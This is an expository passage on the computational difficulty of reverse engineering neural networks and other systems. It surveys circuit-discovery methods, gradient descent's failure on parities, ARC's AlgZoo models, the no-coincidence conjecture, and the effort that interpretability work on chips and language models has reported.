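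Suppose the model has S blocks of width d, each text has n tokens (words or parts of words), and the investigator measures L locations. Beyond the forward pass that both methods need, and ignoring constant factors, the costs per text are:

- EAP-ig: 12Snd²(2 + f) + 12Sn²d + Ld
- CircuitLasso: L(L − 1)d²/(2√ε)

Here f is the width of the model's feedforward layers divided by d, and ε is the error allowed in the regression. If the texts are short compared with the width, doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute both methods need. Doubling both the number of blocks and the number of locations measured doubles the compute for EAP-ig and quadruples it for CircuitLasso.

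CircuitLasso therefore requires less computation only when the texts are long enough. According to the formulas, the threshold is about 32 tokens with 12 blocks, 24 locations, an f of 4 and an ε of 0.0001, and about 132 tokens with 48 blocks and 96 locations. If the investigator replaces neurons with the more numerous features of a sparse autoencoder, the computation required for the regression grows with the square of the number of features.

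Both methods need a polynomial amount of computation because they solve an easier problem than finding the smallest sufficient circuit. CircuitLasso looks for linear relationships between activations and doesn't check whether the resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour. Yin and colleagues report that it matched the accuracy of existing methods on 16 synthetic tasks with known circuits and on one real language task. This is evidence that CircuitLasso finds the right connections in those cases, but it doesn't guarantee the same in a new model.

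### What the proofs imply for trained networks

The hardness proofs use networks built from a puzzle, and nobody has shown that training produces similar ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a "benevolent" structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which heuristics found circuits that were larger than necessary or didn't reproduce the network's behaviour.

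This evidence is weak because a heuristic can fail on an easy problem if it is a poor heuristic or was designed to find something else. For example, there is no reason to expect a method that tests circuits on a sample of inputs to find one that works on all inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, any polynomial-time algorithm for the hard problems must fail in more than a small number of cases. Such results concern the number of wrong answers at each input size, not the proportion. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the length of their description, so an algorithm could fail on exponentially many networks and still be right about nearly all of them.

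On the other hand, the hard networks don't need perfectly tuned weights. If we set the threshold of the clique network's output neuron halfway between two and three active pairs, random errors in the weights don't change which small circuits are sufficient, as long as the errors are well below 1/N² for a network of N neurons. The small errors left by training would therefore not make such a network easy by themselves.

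Researchers could test trained networks more directly by trying to solve the exact problem on them. The local versions of several queries are NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into satisfiability problems and run existing solvers, which are often fast in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this approach and also propose studying learned weights to support a future average-case analysis.

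Hadad and colleagues did something similar on small image networks. They looked for "blocking sets" of up to three parts, where every working circuit must contain at least one part from each set. A solver then found the smallest group of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set they had found. No working circuit can be smaller than this group. Finding such a group is NP-hard in general, but in some runs a simple search that considered one part at a time produced a circuit of the same size, which proves that the circuit was the smallest possible. So for at least some small trained networks, finding the smallest circuit is not hard in practice.

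## Which instances evolution, engineering and training produce

Random formulas and random automata are convenient to analyse, but the systems that people study aren't drawn at random. They come from processes of search or design, each of which produces some mechanisms far more readily than others. Knowledge of these processes is therefore indirect evidence of how hard their products are to reverse engineer. Attempts to reverse engineer particular systems are more direct evidence, but few people have recorded how much work theirs took.

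### Functions that training does not find

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how quickly the average error would change with each weight. These rates of change make up the gradient. The method then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training works only if the gradient depends noticeably on the function the network is supposed to learn.

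Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed that gradient-based training can fail to learn parities. They picked a random subset of d on/off inputs and trained a network to tell whether an odd or even number of inputs in that subset were on. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at about 30 inputs the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

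Their explanation is that the signal in the gradient vanishes. With squared error, the target affects the gradient only through the correlation between the correct answers, written as +1 or −1, and the sensitivity of the network's output to each weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and the sensitivities can't correlate strongly with many of them. The squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², the mean square of the sensitivities, so the squared correlation with a random parity is at most G²/2^d on average.

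With 30 inputs, the signal is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. An estimate of the gradient from N examples has a random error of about G/√N, so detecting the signal takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible combinations of input values. A deeper or wider network doesn't help, because the argument holds for any architecture.

Algorithms other than gradient descent can learn parities easily. Given 40 random examples of a parity on 30 inputs, Gaussian elimination identifies the inputs it depends on about 99.9 per cent of the time. No efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions, but gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn in a fraction of a second. This suggests that training seldom produces networks whose overall behaviour looks random, although someone could write such a function into the weights by hand.

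Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also connect their result to statistical queries. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients uses only averages over examples, so the 2010 lower bound for random automata applies to it as well.

These limits depend on how the training is set up. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from specially designed weights that don't depend on the parity. Small batches help because averaging over many examples cancels the signal, while an update from a single example depends fully on its label. With ordinary random starting weights, gradient descent can fail to learn even a parity that is fixed in advance. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the average size of the gradient by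 e^(−|S|/9) for a parity of |S| inputs, once |S| passes a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For 1,800 inputs, the bound is about 10^−87.

Feedback on intermediate steps makes a larger practical difference. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example was a set of k small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on this label learned slowly, and made no progress when k was large. A network also trained on the direction of each slope learned much faster, in 2,500 training steps, while the first network was trained for 20,000. Text written by people contains many worked solutions, so a language model may learn functions from it that it could not have learned from final answers alone.

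Evolution faces a similar restriction, at least in the model that Leslie Valiant proposed in *Evolvability* (2009). Each organism in this model has a function that maps circumstances to responses. Mutations change the function slightly, and selection favours variants that respond well on average over many experiences. Because selection acts only on average performance, any function that can evolve this way can also be learned from statistical queries, which rules out parities. Real evolution has also had intermediate rewards, since a half-finished adaptation can be useful for something else.

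### Simple functions and readable mechanisms

Training also seems to favour simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network with seven on/off inputs and recorded which function each draw produced. Some functions came up repeatedly, although if all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about one in seven billion billion. The frequent functions had tables of outputs that a standard compression method could shorten a great deal.

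The number of possible functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a learner without a strong bias towards simple functions would almost always end up with a complicated one that fits the examples. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that the networks' bias is strong enough to offset this growth. When they chose starting weights that weakened the bias, the networks generalised worse on simple targets.

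Such results suggest that trained networks are less likely to behave pseudorandomly, because no fast compression method can shorten a pseudorandom function's table. But they don't imply that the mechanism is easy to find. A combination lock's table is all zeros except for a single 1, so it is extremely compressible, but the lock is hard to open by trial and error. A simple function can also have a complicated implementation. The network built from the clique problem just copies its input, but finding its smallest circuit is NP-hard in general.

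Nobody trained that network, so it can't show whether training turns simple functions into obscure mechanisms. *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, allows a more direct test. The Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to explain neural networks, trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters on easy tasks. It has spent the most time on models that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

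The smallest of these reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. In an ideal version, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first number, x₀, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second, x₁. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the final values are 2 and 0. Only the first neuron is active, which means x₁ is larger, so the answer is the position of x₀.

The trained model does almost the same thing, but in some cases it weighs the two numbers differently by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when they are nearly equal. A short geometric calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

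The Center defines explaining a network as doing a calculation like this, which estimates the network's accuracy from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with one made by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. The other is "surprise accounting", which counts how many bits of luck it would take for the weights to have the properties that the explanation relies on. The total for the ten-parameter model is about 40 bits, of which 22 are for two pairs of nearly equal coefficients. An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training put into the weights, and the Center thinks the ten-parameter model plausibly meets this condition.

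Checking every linear region of the function, as in that case, quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. For a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and they say they more or less fully understand the model.

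The next model they studied in depth has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), another records how much the latest number raised that maximum, and the others compute maxima that help show what happens when one number is left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy.

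They used the idea of leaving out one number at a time to build their own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 per cent accuracy. The task is therefore clear and has a known algorithm, but training found a different arrangement, and knowing one good solution has not been enough to decode it. If one accepts the Center's strict standard, this is a counterexample to the idea that a simple function must have a readable mechanism. It doesn't prove that the model is inherently hard to explain, since a better method might still succeed.

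### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Center keeps looking for such explanations because it expects them to exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. A neural network that performs far better than a random one would be a coincidence of the same kind if nothing in its weights explained its performance.

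The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits. The circuits take 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, about 1,024 of them would give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The probability that none would is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445.

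Some circuits do have the property, and for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a fixed checking program can recognise the explanation. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
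- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The 99 per cent figure makes this much weaker than requiring a proof. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. This is because P can encode whether any input satisfies a given logical circuit. From that circuit, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the original outputs 1 and flips them when the original outputs 0. The reversible circuit then has property P exactly when no input satisfies the original.

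Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Center thinks it may be impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that with one plausible extra assumption, a weak version implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest stating the conjecture for neural networks instead of circuits. They prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. An ordinary ReLU averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only if one subtracts that amount.

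Even if the conjecture is true, reverse engineering could remain hard, because the conjecture is that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. An obfuscated program can have a short explanation that its author knows but no reader can efficiently recover. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that reading the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. The Center plans to watch the network during training and note each new piece of structure as it appears. This is a further form of access, available only for artificial networks whose developers cooperate.

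### Estimating what a network does from its weights

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed a more practical version of the same idea, the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that whatever one can estimate by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm can estimate at least as well from the network's weights, given suitable advice about their structure. The Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as full understanding by an algorithm rather than partial understanding by a person.

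A single neuron shows why this can take less computation than sampling. Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and receives two independent standard normal inputs. Its weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would take about 85,000 runs to estimate that average with a typical error of 0.01.

In later layers, the sums are no longer exactly normal and the neurons are correlated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the input distribution and updates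 the cumulants layer by layer, up to some order K, without running the network on any input.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with random weights, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method reaches an error of about ε in time proportional to n/ε², when ε is at most on the order of 1/n. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when cumulants up to order K are tracked, the mean squared error grows as the Kth power of the number of layers, so at K = 4 doubling the depth would multiply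 the error by 16.

The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. One test estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, the relative error was under 30 per cent. With the same computation, sampling would usually find no such event and give an estimate of zero. Trial and error fails to find a combination lock for the same reason, but the method was successful on random networks, which are unlikely to contain locks.

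Training adds structure that might help a human reader but makes a network harder for this method, which assumes randomness. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train one small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees cover only random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and that the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track.

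The Alignment Research Center's earlier work included small trained language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then turned to random networks as a simpler case. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives the Center's interim results for several other random problems, none with learned parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

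### Learning human behaviour from data

Cognitive scientists try to infer how a mind works mostly from what people do. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) treat this inference as the computational problem of finding the capacity or algorithm behind a person's observed behaviour. They prove that the problem is intractable or even uncomputable at each level of explanation they consider. The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard human minds are to reverse engineer.

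A later theorem by some of the same researchers attracted more attention because it seemed to concern a task companies were already attempting. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who can sample situations and human responses to them, and may use any learning method. She must produce a program of limited size that responds as a human might, slightly more often than chance. They prove that no efficient method can always do this unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, and conclude that in practice nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data.

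The proof uses Hirahara's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some small program predicts from data that no small program predicts. An engineer with a method that worked for every source of examples could tell the two apart by running it on the data and checking whether the resulting program predicted anything.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replies that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof lets them come from any distribution, including the artificial ones in Hirahara's construction, whereas human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data are hard, and account for the biases of actual learning systems, such as a preference for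 simple functions.

This objection seems decisive against applying the theorem to people. The threshold is only slightly better than chance, and predictions of real data often pass it easily. In English text, always guessing that the next letter is "e" is right about three times as often as picking one of the 26 letters at random. In Hirahara's hard cases, no program of the relevant size reaches the threshold.

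A defender of the theorem could answer that "structure" is not yet an argument, since nobody has named a property of human behaviour that provably makes it efficient to learn well. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is intractable. The debate is also only about imitation. If a program responded exactly as people do, cognitive scientists would still have to find out whether it works the way a brain does.

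### How much work real systems have taken

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience would explain a system that people already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. The simulation has 3,510 transistors, and they treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

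"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor of a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Some were needed only for Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose components, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other standard analyses, such as measuring correlations between transistors or activity in different regions, also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

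The chip's designers understood it, and enthusiasts had reconstructed the circuit used in the simulation from photographs, so the chip should not be counted as a hard instance. They had a different form of access and knew how engineers build processors. Removing transistors in pairs would have taken about 6.2 million experiments per game and probably would not have provided that knowledge.

Engineers' habits also help when the original design is secret. Wiesen, Albartus and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* that turning a chip's design into a list of gates and connections removes the labels, module boundaries and hierarchy. An analyst can still easily find the finite-state machines that control the chip, because each has a characteristic feedback loop. Designers have tried to hide these machines by adding dummy states and many extra transitions. Several such schemes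 came with security proofs, but Marc Fyrbiak and colleagues broke them with a partly automated analysis that could tell the added parts from the original ones. Even deliberate obfuscation can therefore leave regularities that the proofs did not consider.

Researchers have mostly explained large language models one behaviour at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. The circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This result covers one narrow behaviour and does not show what the same heads do in other sentences.

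Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, responds to individual prompts. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

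Explanations of this kind usually describe a simplified stand-in for parts of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) say that methods which trace circuits in the actual model don't yet scale to the most advanced language models. They tested how stable the stand-ins are by rewording sentences for five small language models and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. With a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the 20 in the worst-affected layer, and a full paraphrase left about two.

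Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. But Ladner and Althoff also measured the mismatch between the stand-ins and GPT-2 directly, and found that it grows in later layers. A special training method reduced the proven upper limit on the mismatch by about 90 per cent for one layer.

The table puts these attempts side by side.

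| System | Size | Reported work | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 (Jonas and Kording) | 3,510 transistors | Removal of every transistor in three games, plus other analyses | Patterns found, but not the chip's known organisation |
| Smallest AlgZoo model discussed | 10 parameters | A few calculations from the weights | All |
| Next AlgZoo model | 32 parameters | Two sets of notes | More or less all |
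| Larger AlgZoo model | 432 parameters | "Substantial effort" | 5 of 16 neurons, approximately |
| GPT-2 small, one task (Wang and colleagues) | 144 attention heads | No hours given | 87% of the preference for the right name |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Undisclosed | A few hours per short prompt | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |

No published study appears to have fitted a growth rate to figures like these, and these couldn't support one because the rows use different units of size and different standards of success. The GPT-2 circuit looks far more successful than the work on the 432-parameter model mainly because it was judged by a lower standard. A survey quoted earlier, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, but this is a judgement and not a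 measured trend.

Wiesen and colleagues describe five psychology experiments by Lee and Johnson-Laird in which participants worked out the hidden circuit that controls a light. The problems became significantly harder as more components depended on one another in producing the output. They were also harder when the circuit used negated rules, such as "not both" instead of "both". The puzzles were small, and the results don't show whether difficulty grows polynomially or exponentially.

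Wiesen and colleagues planned to collect better data by giving students four realistic chip-analysis projects and using software that timestamps every action. They were still collecting the data when they published the plan. Measuring a growth rate would also require similar systems of increasing size, judged by the same standard, with the hours spent on failed attempts included. AlgZoo could supply the systems, since its designers can vary the number of neurons and the sequence length separately, but the Center's account of the three models doesn't say how many hours each one took.
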